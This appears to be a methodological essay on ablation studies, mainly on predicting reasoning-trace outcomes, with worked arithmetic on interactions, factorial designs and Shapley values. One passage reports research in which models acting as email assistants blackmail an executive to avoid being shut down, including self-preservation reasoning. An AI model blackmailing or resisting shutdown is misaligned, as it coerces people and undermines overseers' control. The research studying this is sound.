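Replacing the entropy weights with equal weights may still remove more than intended. Rare clusters often get the full weight of 1 because their few traces happen to agree, so the entropy weights favor rare clusters as well as clusters whose traces mostly share an outcome. Search engines have long given rare words more weight without using any information about correct answers. Testing a variant that weights clusters by rarity alone would show whether the outcomes add anything. If it did as well as the full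 method, rarity weights could replace the entropy weights, even though equal weights do considerable harm.

### Replacing a sentence in a trace

When a sentence is removed from a model's reasoning, the model writes another one. The new sentence may express the same idea, so it is hard to tell how much any single sentence matters.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had the model write a replacement for each removed sentence and then checked it. They picked 10 competition-style math problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times from just before it and 100 times from just after it. They then compared the two sets of final answers using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is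 zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

In many continuations in the first set, the model only rewords the original sentence slightly. Bogdan and colleagues therefore checked the first new sentence of each continuation and counted only those where it differed in meaning from the original, which they defined as an embedding similarity below the median for their data, about 0.8.

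Suppose the model gets the right answer in 80 of 100 continuations that keep a sentence. When the sentence is removed, 60 of 100 continuations restate the same idea, and 48 of those are correct. The other 40 differ in meaning, and only 12 of those are correct. Removing the sentence therefore lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 60%, a drop of 20 percentage points. Among those 40 alone, accuracy is 30%, a drop of 50 points, so including the restatements hides more than half of the effect.

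Bogdan and colleagues also tried an older approach, in which the researcher stops the model after each sentence and makes it answer at once. A demand for an answer then replaces all the reasoning that would have followed. Calculations were the most important kind of sentence by this measure, but sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more when the model could continue freely. A plan may not improve an immediate answer but still lead to the calculation that produces the right one. That calculation changes the immediate answer a great deal, but the model would probably have carried it out anyway once it had the plan.

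A more literal way to remove a sentence is to leave it in the text and block the model's attention to it. Blocking attention could put the model in a state that never occurred in training, so Bogdan and colleagues checked the results against resampling. The two measures of how much one sentence affects another were positively correlated in 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures only direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

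*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether it matters who writes the replacement. In its test scenario, a model acting as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers tried to prevent this by inserting a sentence that expressed, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. These sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from a different trace by the same model. For comparison, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences at that point and kept those with the intended meaning.

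The inserted sentences had almost no effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences the model wrote itself at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and some kinds eliminated blackmail. A second scenario, about whistleblowing, gave similar results. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues explain that foreign text triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites the sentence. A researcher who tested only handwritten sentences might conclude that doubt doesn't influence the decision.

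Their analysis of the text around each insertion only partly supports this. In the blackmail scenario, 24% to 28% of inserted sentences had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11% of the model's own. But the share that changed the plan was almost the same, at 62% to 65% for inserted sentences and 67% for the model's own. The much larger effect of the model's own sentences therefore mostly doesn't appear as an immediate change of plan. Those sentences may also refer to the situation more specifically than handwritten ones do, in which case some of the difference would come from their content rather than from who wrote them.

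Filtering the first new sentence isn't always enough, because the model can return to the removed idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled each time the idea returned, until it stayed out of the trace, and recorded how many rounds this took. Sentences about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them changed the rate more. With the simpler measure, which allows ideas to return, all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important.

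Deleting text and replacing it can also lead to the same conclusion. In *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026) deleted the beginning, middle or end of reasoning traces, and the model's answers changed least when the middle was missing. They then had a model write a substitute for each segment and measured the perplexity of the original answer, which is 1 if the model gives that answer a probability of 1 and rises as the probability falls. The perplexity was 1.54 for the original traces, 1.56 with a new beginning, 1.58 with a new end and 1.52 with a new middle. These differences are small, but the order is the same as with deletion. When two such different methods agree, the result is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

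### What the model uses and what the predictor uses

Removing a sentence from a trace and removing the sliding window from a prediction method test different things. Bogdan and colleagues changed the text that the model was continuing, so if its answers changed, the model must have been using that text. Tyagi and colleagues changed only the prediction method. All six of their variants used the same finished traces to predict the same measured shares of correct answers. Their ablation shows which parts the predictor needs, but it doesn't show what the model uses, because the predictor can use information that the model doesn't.

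A sentence that announces a decision is the clearest example of a step that predicts the answer but barely affects it. When Macar and colleagues studied how a model decides whether to invite a job applicant to an interview, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" went with a final "no" 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier text had already settled the matter. The weights in Tyagi and colleagues' method favor this kind of sentence, giving a cluster with a 99/1 split an entropy weight of 0.92. Removing the weights makes the predictions worse, but this could happen even if the model needed none of the heavily weighted steps to reach its answer.

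The predictor can also be just as accurate without a step that the model needs. Suppose every trace for a problem multiplies the same two numbers, and the model could not solve the problem otherwise. If half the traces fail for some other reason, the cluster for the multiplication has a 50/50 split between right and wrong answers, so its weight is zero.

Accurate predictions alone don't show how a language model reaches its answer. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* offers nine tasks for methods that analyze chains of thought. On data unlike the training data, simple predictors based on word frequencies often beat language models that read the reasoning. The paper requires testing on such data because a predictor can otherwise succeed by learning accidental features of a badly built dataset. But even if a predictor based on word counts stays accurate on new data, that is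 no evidence that the model decides by counting words.

To learn about the model as well as the predictor, researchers would have to intervene on the traces. For a given cluster, they could find where the model takes that step and compare continuations that include it with continuations in which the model writes something with a different meaning. They would also have to check that the idea doesn't return later. If clusters with high entropy weights had large effects on the answer, the weights would describe something about the model as well as the predictor.

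For the job applications, Macar and colleagues used a similar method that took less compute. They took eight resumes, each in several versions with different applicants' names, and collected 500 traces for each version. They then had the model continue once from every sentence and sorted the sentences for each resume into 32 clusters. They measured a cluster's effect as the average change in the rate of "yes" after the model wrote a sentence from it. One continuation is almost no evidence of a single sentence's effect, but the average over hundreds of traces can be quite precise. Sentences that described the applicant as overqualified, for example, lowered the rate of "yes".

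The same design would work for the puzzles of Tyagi and colleagues. Each puzzle has 1,000 traces of about 33 nodes, so one continuation per node would require about 33,000 continuations, roughly twice as many as they used to measure the true shares. This would show which clusters affect the model's answer. It would not help with the number 20 or the weighted average, which affect only the predictor, because the model doesn't look up similar traces when it solves a puzzle.

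### Fixed or re-tuned settings

Tyagi and colleagues chose the number 20 and the two similarity thresholds of 0.75 for the full method, so a variant that keeps these settings may do worse than it could.

The unweighted variant is a likely case. In the full method, poor matches among the best 20 traces do little harm because their low scores give them little weight. With equal weights, they count as much as the good matches. Suppose the true share is 0.70, five traces score 10 each and four of them are correct, and the other fifteen score 2 each and six of them are correct.

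| Method | Prediction | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 20 traces | 52/80 = 0.65 | 0.05 | |
| Equal weights, 20 traces | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Equal weights, 5 traces | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The weights appear to add 0.15 when the version with equal weights also uses 20 traces. They add only 0.05 when that version uses a more suitable number of traces. The other 0.10 came from keeping 20 traces when that number no longer suited the method.

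Let s be the settings of the full method, and let E(s) and E₋ᵢ(s) be the errors with and without part i. If the settings stay fixed, the effect of removing part i is E₋ᵢ(s) − E(s). If they are re-tuned, the effect is min_t E₋ᵢ(t) − E(s), where t ranges over the settings the researcher is willing to try. The re-tuned effect can't be larger than the fixed-settings effect on the problems used for tuning, but it can be on new problems, because settings that suit one problem may fail on another.

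Keeping the settings fixed means that only the part changes, so a difference in results can't be due to a new setting. It is also the right test for someone who has the finished method and wants to know whether a part can be removed without retuning the rest. Fixed settings also give the researcher less freedom to search for a good result. Anyone who tries thirty settings for a variant on six puzzles will find one that does well on those six, perhaps by luck.

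Li and Janson tune only the replacement for a removed component and hold the rest of the network fixed, because they want to explain the existing network. If they retrained the whole network after the removal, they would instead learn whether some network could do without that component.

But the claim that a part is essential concerns that different question. It means that no reasonable version of the method does as well without the part, and testing one version with settings chosen for another can't establish this. Each variant should be tuned as thoroughly as the full method was, on the same AIME problem or on new ones, but never on the six test puzzles. This would take little extra work, except that use_sentences would need new clusters for each threshold.

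Fixed settings tend to make variants look worse than they are, so this objection applies less to the small effects in this study than to the large ones. For example, a similarity threshold of 0.75 may well be too strict for sentences. A sentence can combine several ideas, so two sentences that share one idea will tend to be less similar than two chunks that express it. The sentence variant still did nearly as well as the full method, and a better threshold could only strengthen the case for sentences. The conclusion that weighting the average is essential is less secure, because fixed settings may have made the variant without weighting look worse than it is.

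A simple compromise is to run both versions with several numbers of traces, say 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* lists ablation at a single setting among the common mistakes. If equal weights do worse than score weights at all five numbers, the choice of 20 can't explain the difference. If they do worse only at 20 and above, the choice of 20 probably explains it.

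Re-tuning also needs a limit, because changing a setting can bring back the part that the researcher removed. In no_sliding, the obvious setting to adjust is the length of the first window. Adding ten nodes would let the method find matches that start a little late. But if the window is as long as the trace, the method again looks for a match anywhere, which the variant was meant to prevent.

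## When the effect of one part depends on another

Removing one part from the complete method measures the effect of that removal when every other part is present. The effect could be quite different if another part were already gone. Two parts interact when the effect of removing one depends on whether the other is present.

### A formula for two parts

Let E₋₁ and E₋₂ be the errors without part 1 and without part 2, and let E₋₁₂ be the error without either. The interaction is

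I = (E₋₁₂ − E₋₂) − (E₋₁ − E) = E₋₁₂ − E₋₁ − E₋₂ + E

The first bracket is the effect of removing part 1 when part 2 is already gone, and the second is the effect of removing part 1 when part 2 is still there. If they are equal, I is zero, and the effect of removing both parts is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A one-at-a-time ablation measures E, E₋₁ and E₋₂ but not E₋₁₂, so it can't detect an interaction, however large.

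If I is positive, the parts are redundant. Each can replace the other, so removing both raises the error by more than the sum of the single effects. If I is negative, the parts have synergy. Each depends on the other, so removing both raises the error by less than that sum. The earlier two-part method has an error of 0.20 when complete and 0.40 with both parts removed. If both parts do the same job, removing one leaves the error at 0.20, and I = 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.20. If neither works without the other, removing one raises the error to 0.40, and I = 0.40 − 0.40 − 0.40 + 0.20 = −0.20.

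This kind of redundancy seems to occur in real systems. In *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, Chong (2026) studied a program that retrieves passages from long documents to answer questions about them. The program had four optional features, and Chong tested all 16 combinations on 24 questions with two language models. One feature checks a draft answer for missing points and retrieves more text to cover them. Another matches the question against the document's table of contents and loads whole sections. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5.

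| Features in use | Average quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 4.35 | |
| All but the table of contents | 4.30 | 0.05 |
| All but the completeness check | 4.11 | 0.24 |
| Neither of these two | 3.77 | 0.58 |

The losses from removing each feature alone add up to 0.29, half of the loss from removing both. Someone who removed only the table of contents from the complete program would conclude that it hardly matters, although adding it to the bare program raised quality by 0.30. Both features probably find text that the first retrieval missed, so either one can find much of the text that the other would find.

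Each of these averages has a standard error of about 0.1, so an interaction calculated from four of them is very uncertain. In Chong's better estimate, which uses all 16 combinations, the completeness check added 0.51 without the table of contents and 0.27 with it. But Chong calls this interaction only suggestive. It was the only one of eleven whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero, which could easily happen by chance, and it shrank when two other language models graded the answers.

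The choice of error measure can also create an apparent synergy. Suppose the full method has an average squared error of 0.0025, and removing either part adds 0.06 whether or not the other is present. The squared errors are then 0.0025 for the full method, 0.0625 with either part removed and 0.1225 with both removed, so there is no interaction. Their square roots are 0.05, 0.25 and 0.35, so the interaction in RMSE is 0.35 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.10. When both removals raise the error, taking the root can make independent parts look synergistic but not redundant.

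### Removing selection and weights together

The prediction method of Tyagi and colleagues contains a redundancy because it uses each trace's score twice, first to select the best 20 traces and then to weight them in the final average. The use_all_rollouts variant removes only the selection, and the unweighted variant removes only the weights, so the prediction still depends on the prefix in both.

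Without selection or weights, the method does not use the scores. All 1,000 traces count equally, and the prediction is the share of them that ended in a correct answer. Every prefix of a problem therefore gets the same prediction, however much of the solution it contains.

The five invented traces show how much the effect of one part can depend on another. The prefix was A-B-C, the true share of correct answers was 0.75, and the full method kept the best three traces.

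| | Score weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Best three traces | 0.706 (error 0.044) | 0.667 (error 0.083) |
| All five traces | 0.706 (error 0.044) | 0.400 (error 0.350) |

Removing selection has no effect when traces are weighted by score, but raises the error by 0.267 when they are weighted equally. The interaction is 0.350 − 0.044 − 0.083 + 0.044 = 0.267. Selection and score weights both exclude the last two traces, which ended in wrong answers and have scores of zero, so selection is needed to exclude them only when the weights are equal.

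Tyagi and colleagues call the use of the top 20 traces a secondary detail, but this is true only while the average is weighted. If someone dropped the selection because of that conclusion, and later replaced the weighted average with a plain one to save effort, the resulting method would ignore the prefix.

How bad this would be on the six puzzles depends on how much the true shares vary between prefixes. For a method that makes the same guess c for every prefix,

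RMSE² = (standard deviation of the true shares)² + (average true share − c)²

The prefixes come from randomly chosen traces, so their average true share should be close to the overall share of correct traces. The second term would then be small. Suppose the true shares average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.25. Guessing 0.80 every time gives an RMSE of 0.25, while guessing 0.50 gives 0.39. The variant without selection or weights would therefore be a harder baseline to beat than the constant 50% the researchers used. Comparing its error with the full method's would show how much accuracy the method gains by reading the prefix. Its prediction takes only one division per problem to calculate.

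The entropy weights, like selection, may limit the influence of traces that match the prefix poorly. Suppose the best 20 traces share ten nodes with the prefix, made up of six restatements of the question with a weight of 0.03 each and four decisive steps with a weight of 0.92 each. The other 980 share only the six restatements. The scores are 3.86 and 0.18, so even if all 1,000 traces count, the best 20 hold 30% of the total weight. If every node had a weight of 1, the scores would be 10 and 6, and the best 20 would hold only 3%, so dropping selection would do much more harm. The small effect of use_all_rollouts may therefore depend on both the entropy weights and the weighted average.

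The five traces also show a synergy between the sliding window and the entropy weights. Removing the window raises the error by 0.106 and removing the entropy weights raises it by 0.039, but removing both raises it by only 0.106. The entropy weights help here by increasing the influence of the third trace, D-E-F-C, which shares only the informative node C with the prefix. Without the sliding window, the method never finds that C, so the entropy weights do not change the error. Adding the two single effects gives 0.145, which counts 0.039 of the gain twice.

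### What "locally optimal" leaves open

A solution is locally optimal if no single small step improves it. Tyagi and colleagues call their procedure locally optimal in the sense that removing one part at a time never lowered the average error on the six puzzles. But there are 63 ways to remove one or more of the six parts. The study tested only the six single removals and left the other 57 untested, including all 15 pairs.

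Two changes that each make the method worse on their own can still improve it together. Suppose the true share in the five traces is 0.80 and the program breaks ties between equally long matches by taking the earlier node.

| Method | Scores of the first three traces | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.5, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.706 | 0.094 |
| strict_subsequence | 1.5, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.960 | 0.160 |
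| ignore_entropy | 3, 2, 1 | 0.667 | 0.133 |
| Both changes | 3, 1, 1 | 0.800 | 0 |

Removing selection leaves the error at 0.094, and removing either of the remaining two parts raises it. So no single removal lowers the error, but a simpler method that both forbids gaps and ignores entropy predicts the share exactly. Forbidding gaps pushes the prediction too high because the second trace, which ended in a wrong answer, keeps only the 0.1 for node A. Ignoring entropy pushes the prediction too low, and in this example the two effects cancel. Because the prefix is invented, it can't show that this happens on the real puzzles, only that the six single removals can't rule it out.

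A real AI agent showed a similar pattern. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, gave a small Llama model up to five components: tools, planning, memory, step-by-step reasoning and reflection on its own work. The agent answered questions that require combining several facts, and was scored on how well its answers overlapped with the correct ones. Averaged over ten runs, the agent with all five components scored 0.177. It scored 0.181 without reflection and 0.170 without memory. These two removals would give a developer little reason to change the agent, even though it scored 0.233 with tools alone.

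### Compensation inside language models

Parts of a language model can also compensate for one another, which makes ablations hard to interpret. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured the importance of each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". A layer's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit (the score that the model turns into a probability) of the model's top answer. Its total effect is the change in that logit when the researchers replace the layer's output and let the later layers respond.

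For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. This was unexpected, because removing a layer could also disrupt the layers that build on it, which would make the total effect at least as large. When the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer. Later MLP blocks, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses made up for about 70% of the lost logit. One earlier explanation was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

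Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect with single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. (Nanda is also one of the four researchers behind *Global CoT Analysis*.) They defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

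Some of this compensation comes from a normalization step near the end of the model, which divides the combined output of all the components by its overall size. Removing a head usually makes that output smaller, so the division amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this may account for 30% of self-repair. Another cause is erasure. If one component adds x to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x.

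The prediction rule of Tyagi and colleagues also normalizes, by dividing by the sum of the scores. In the five traces, no_sliding removes the third trace's score of 0.9, which lowers the sum from 3.4 to 2.5. Dividing by the old sum would lower the prediction from 0.706 to 0.441. Dividing by the new sum gives 0.600, which makes up for 60% of that drop. The effect of a removal in this method therefore already includes some compensation from the normalization.

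More recent work suggests that layers cancel parts of each other's output even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the contributions of neighboring layers in intact models. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighboring contributions was about −0.2, while layers further apart mostly had unrelated or reinforcing contributions. The pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during it. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the strength of the next layer's correction also changed.

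This resembles erasure, and it could explain why removing one layer does less damage than expected, because the next layer has less to correct. But it can't be the full explanation, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model family in which other researchers first noticed backup heads.

McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a small ablation effect that a component is unimportant. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this when the goal is to find the main components behind a task. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even when other components partly compensate for their removal, but borderline components may be misclassified. The three small effects in the study by Tyagi and colleagues are borderline cases, and at least one of them, the effect of selection, comes from removing a part that another part can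 replace.

### Testing every combination

Researchers can find all the interactions by testing every combination of parts, which is called a full factorial design. Six parts that are each present or absent give 2⁶ = 64 variants. For each pair of parts, the other four can be set in 16 ways, and each setting gives one value of I. The average of these 16 values is the pair's average interaction, and the variation among them shows whether that interaction depends on a third part.

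For this prediction method, the design takes little compute, because five of the six changes only re-score existing traces. The sixth, replacing chunks with sentences, requires new clusters, but the researchers already built them for use_sentences, and all 32 variants with sentences could use them. Clustering itself can't be a seventh part to switch on and off, because entropy weights need clusters. Only 49 of the 64 variants are distinct, because the 16 that lack both selection and score weights all make the same prediction.

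Factorial designs take much more computation when each variant requires new training or new answers from a model. Fostiropoulos and Itti needed more than two thousand trained models for their ablations. Researchers in this position often test only a balanced subset of the combinations, which is called a fractional factorial design.

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to a small language model. Of the 32 possible combinations, Sengupta trained the 16 with an odd number of changes switched on, twice each. One change, a gate on the attention output, lowered the loss by 0.019 when added alone to the unchanged model. Averaged over the 16 combinations, the gate had almost no effect on the loss (an increase of 0.0018), so a developer who had tested it only by itself would have overestimated its value.

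The larger improvements mostly added up, but some interactions appeared in both rounds of training. Switching to the Muon optimizer lowered the loss by 0.051 on average. If interactions among three or more changes are negligible, Muon's measured interaction with a new type of memory layer implies a reduction of about 0.063 without that layer and 0.038 with it.

Sengupta needs that assumption because half the combinations are missing. In the 16 that remain, the gate is on exactly when an even number of the other four changes are on. The comparison that measures the gate's effect therefore also measures the four-way interaction among the other changes, and no analysis of these runs can separate the two. Statisticians call this aliasing. Training each model twice reduces the noise but does not remove the aliasing.

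Testing a smaller fraction of the possible combinations causes more aliasing, meaning that more effects are mixed together and can't be measured separately. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, studied four aids for a coding agent that writes input files for scientific simulators: document search, an optional error checker, a final check before the agent can stop, and a memory of useful patterns. They rejected one-at-a-time removal because it would miss a case in which search and the final check help only together. They tested 8 of the 16 combinations, which separated the effects of single aids from the interactions between pairs but mixed the pair interactions with one another. For example, one comparison measured the interaction between search and the final check together with the interaction between the error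 checker and the memory, so it couldn't show which pair was responsible.

A fractional design would be a poor choice for the prediction method. When selection and score weights are both removed, the window, the gaps, the entropy weights and the chunks have no effect. The effect of the window therefore depends on a combination of two other parts, and users of fractional designs assume that such interactions are small.

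Interactions among three parts also need a careful definition. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which examines prompts that combine a required format, a persona and a sense of urgency, defines the three-way interaction as the actual result minus the baseline and the three separate effects. That difference includes the interactions between pairs, so if format and urgency interfere with each other while the persona changes nothing, the formula still gives a nonzero three-way interaction. To isolate the effect that requires all three, the researchers would also have to subtract the three pairwise interactions.

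It is unclear how large interactions usually are in systems built from language models. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested 167 of 242 planned configurations of a document-retrieval system. The 28 interactions between pairs of design choices together accounted for less than 20% of the variance in scores for individual samples. Liu tested all 32 combinations of the five agent components and found that adding up the five separate effects explained 92% of the variance between combinations. Including the ten pairwise interactions improved the fit slightly but worsened predictions for left-out combinations.

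Liu concludes from this that developers can assess each component independently. The good fit is only weak support, because one component, tools, accounts for most of the variance. Agents with tools scored 0.204 on average, and agents without them scored 0.043, so any formula that gives tools a large effect will fit the 32 results well. A developer who has already decided to include tools must choose among the 16 combinations that have them, where the differences are much smaller and interactions could easily change the order. Liu also reports that picking components one by one is unreliable, because some help in one combination and do harm in another.

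### Dividing the credit

Researchers who want a single number for each part can use the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Adding parts to a baseline one after another gives credits that depend on the order, so the Shapley value averages each part's credit over all possible orders. Let N be the set of n parts, and let v(S) be the amount by which the parts in a subset S lower the error when the others are absent. The Shapley value of part i is

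φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S of N that don't contain i. The difference in square brackets is the gain from adding part i to S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i.

Selection and score weights can be added in only two orders. In the five traces, the error starts at 0.350 with neither part and ends at 0.044 with both.

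| Order | Credit for selection | Credit for score weights |
|---|---|---|
| Selection first | 0.267 | 0.039 |
| Score weights first | 0 | 0.306 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.133 | 0.173 |

The two Shapley values add up to the whole gain of 0.306, as Shapley values always do. Removing each part on its own gave effects of 0 and 0.039, which together account for about an eighth of the gain.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, applied this formula to agents with four modules (planning, reasoning, acting and reflection). They ran all 16 combinations, using a small Llama model for any module not under test. Their values therefore measure how much better each module is than the Llama version, and a different substitute model could change them. *See and Remember* (2026) uses Shapley values for the three modules of a web-browsing agent and finds that the values differ considerably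 between types of website.

A Shapley value is negative when adding the part makes the agent worse, averaged over all the orders in which the parts can be added. In Liu's experiment, tools had a value of 0.177, while planning had a value of −0.029, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.055 to −0.003.

Shapley values don't show how the parts interact. Suppose a two-part method has an error of 0.20 with both parts and 0.40 with neither. Each part has a Shapley value of 0.10 if both do the same job, and also if neither works without the other. But removing one part leaves the error at 0.20 in the first case and raises it to 0.40 in the second. To decide what to remove, a developer needs the errors for all four combinations of parts.

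The averaging can also include versions of the method that nobody would use. With all six parts of the prediction method, a third of the orders add the sliding window before both selection and score weights. Adding the window then has no effect because the method doesn't yet use the scores, so the window's Shapley value could be well below its effect in the finished method.

### The case for removing one part at a time

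One-at-a-time ablation needs only seven runs for six parts, and it measures each part's effect in the full method. A factorial design reports average effects over many versions, most of which nobody intends to use. Sengupta points out that the gate's near-zero average doesn't mean that removing it from the model with all five changes would help, because the experiment never included that model. Similarly, a half fraction of the 64 variants that contains the full method and every variant with an even number of removals contains none of the six single removals.

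Statisticians have argued about one-at-a-time experiments for decades. Cuthbert Daniel defended them in 1973 for cases where results come quickly and effects are large compared with the noise. Frey and Wang (2006) defended an adaptive version, in which the experimenter keeps each change that helps before trying the next. The adaptive version would leave the prediction method unchanged, because none of the six removals lowered the average error. It would miss any pair of removals that helps only in combination.

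Veronica Czitrom (1999) argued that factorial designs also use their runs more efficiently. In a one-at-a-time ablation, each effect is the difference between two runs. In a balanced design with eight runs, each effect is the difference between the averages of two groups of four, which halves the standard error if the noise in each run is independent. Saltelli and Annoni (2010) objected that one-at-a-time designs explore very few of the possible combinations. With six parts, they cover 7 of 64, and each additional part roughly halves that fraction.

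Czitrom's point about noise matters less here than in a factory or a training run, because running the same scoring rule twice on the same graph and prefixes should give the same predictions. The objection about interactions still applies in full, and the researchers can't use the usual defense that a factorial takes too many runs. The full factorial has only 64 variants, which include the full method and all six single removals, so running it would still give the one-at-a-time results. Alternatively, the researchers could add only the 15 pairwise removals, for 22 variants in total. That would measure every pairwise interaction with the other four parts in place, including the one between selection and score weights.

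Testing 64 variants on six puzzles produces 384 errors but still gives only six independent problems from which to judge how an interaction varies, because a puzzle with unusual traces affects all 64 of its errors. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) deals with the same difficulty in a factorial study that reused its microscope slides across settings. The researchers note that this violates the independence assumption of their analysis, and they use the first round only to generate hypotheses to test at full scale and on new data. Tyagi and colleagues could likewise use the six puzzles to find promising combinations and then test them on new puzzles. Otherwise, the best of the 64 variants may rank first by chance.

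## Why the contributions of clustering and embedding are hard to isolate

All six variants keep the clusters, the embedding model and the second pass with GPT-4o-mini, so the ablation can't measure what any of these contributes. To assess clustering, Tyagi and colleagues instead built three predictors without clusters. They found that all three did much worse than the full method, and took this as a sign that "clusters are a crucial part of our prediction procedure". But even the predictor most similar to the full method differs from it in other ways, and any of those differences could account for the gap.

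### Predicting without clusters

The three predictors use the same embedding model as the full method, and they also keep the 20 traces with the highest scores and weight each trace's outcome by its score. They differ from the full method, and from one another, in how they calculate the scores.

| Predictor | How it scores a trace |
|---|---|
| Whole-trace similarity | Cosine similarity between one embedding of the entire prefix and one of the entire trace |
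| Sentence similarity | Slides a window of L sentences along the trace, compares the prefix and the window position by position, averages the L similarities and takes the best window |
| Chunk similarity | The same, with chunks instead of sentences |

The researchers included chunk similarity to separate the effect of clustering from that of chunking. They also compared the full method with a constant guess of 50% and with Gemini 3 Pro, averaging five answers per prefix.

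On average, all three predictors without clusters and Gemini without traces did worse than the constant guess. Only the full method and Gemini with 20 traces beat it.

Tyagi and colleagues emphasize the near tie with Gemini most, because their graph is only a thirty-fifth the size of the original traces. But Gemini had 20 of the 1,000 traces, about a fiftieth of the text, which is less material than the graph contains. Gemini could also draw on its general knowledge, so the near tie doesn't show whether clustering is a better way to compress the traces than keeping a few of them.

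The researchers also gave Gemini all 1,000 traces for the bagel puzzle alone, which cost about $280. Its error was slightly higher than with 20 traces. Its responses suggested that it was searching the traces for keywords from the prefix, and the researchers suspect that the keywords it chose were too general or too specific. But they had also changed the instructions. With 20 traces, they told Gemini not to calculate a distribution from them, while with 1,000 they asked for a prediction based on them. Either the larger number of traces or the different instructions could explain the higher error.

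### Settled and open prefixes

The researchers also sorted the prefixes by how settled the outcome was. For each prefix, they calculated the share of the 150 continuations that had the less common outcome, correct or incorrect. A share near 0% means the model almost always reaches the same outcome, and a share near 50% means the two outcomes are about equally likely.

| Share of the less common outcome | Error of a constant 50% guess | Result |
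|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.40–0.50 | The full method and Gemini with 20 traces did about equally well; the predictors without clusters did very poorly |
| 10–30% | 0.20–0.40 | All methods did about equally well, with the full method slightly behind some of the others |
| 30–50% | 0–0.20 | The predictors without clusters did best, followed by the full method and then Gemini |

Tyagi and colleagues found that the predictors without clusters gave values between 30% and 50% for the vast majority of prefixes. These values are close to the truth when the outcome is open and far from it when the outcome is settled, whether or not the method has learned anything from the prefix. The last row is therefore not evidence that these predictors are good at judging open prefixes.

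A predictor that learns nothing can easily do worse than a constant guess of 50%. If its 20 traces are effectively a random sample, its prediction is the overall share of correct traces plus sampling noise, which has a standard deviation of about 0.11 when the overall share is near one half. If the average true share across prefixes equals the overall share, this noise makes the predictor worse than the constant guess whenever the overall share is between about 0.39 and 0.61.

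### What changes along with the clusters

Chunk similarity uses the same chunks, the same embedding model and the same sliding window as the full method. Several other things change.

| | Full method | Chunk similarity |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a match | The two chunks belong to the same cluster | Nothing; every pair gets a similarity |
| How the prefix lines up with the window | In order, with gaps allowed | Position by position |
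| How much each chunk counts | By its entropy weight | Equally |
| Where trace outcomes enter | In the entropy weights and the final average | Only in the final average |
| Second opinion on borderline cases | GPT-4o-mini | None |

(The full method adds up its matches, while chunk similarity takes an average. This makes no difference, because every window for a given prefix has the same length.)

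Comparing chunks position by position can miss half of the matches between two similar traces. When a trace has one extra check after the fifth of ten steps, as in the earlier example, at most five chunks line up with their counterparts, wherever the window starts. If counterparts have a similarity of 0.9 and other pairs 0.4, the trace scores 0.65 instead of 0.90. The full method would still count nine of the ten. This may not matter much in practice, since forbidding gaps in the full method did little harm.

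Losing the entropy weights is more serious. The formula for these weights applies only to clusters, so chunk similarity cannot use them. The ignore_entropy variant did significantly worse than the full method even though it kept the clusters. Some of the gap that Tyagi and colleagues attribute to clusters could therefore come from the weights.

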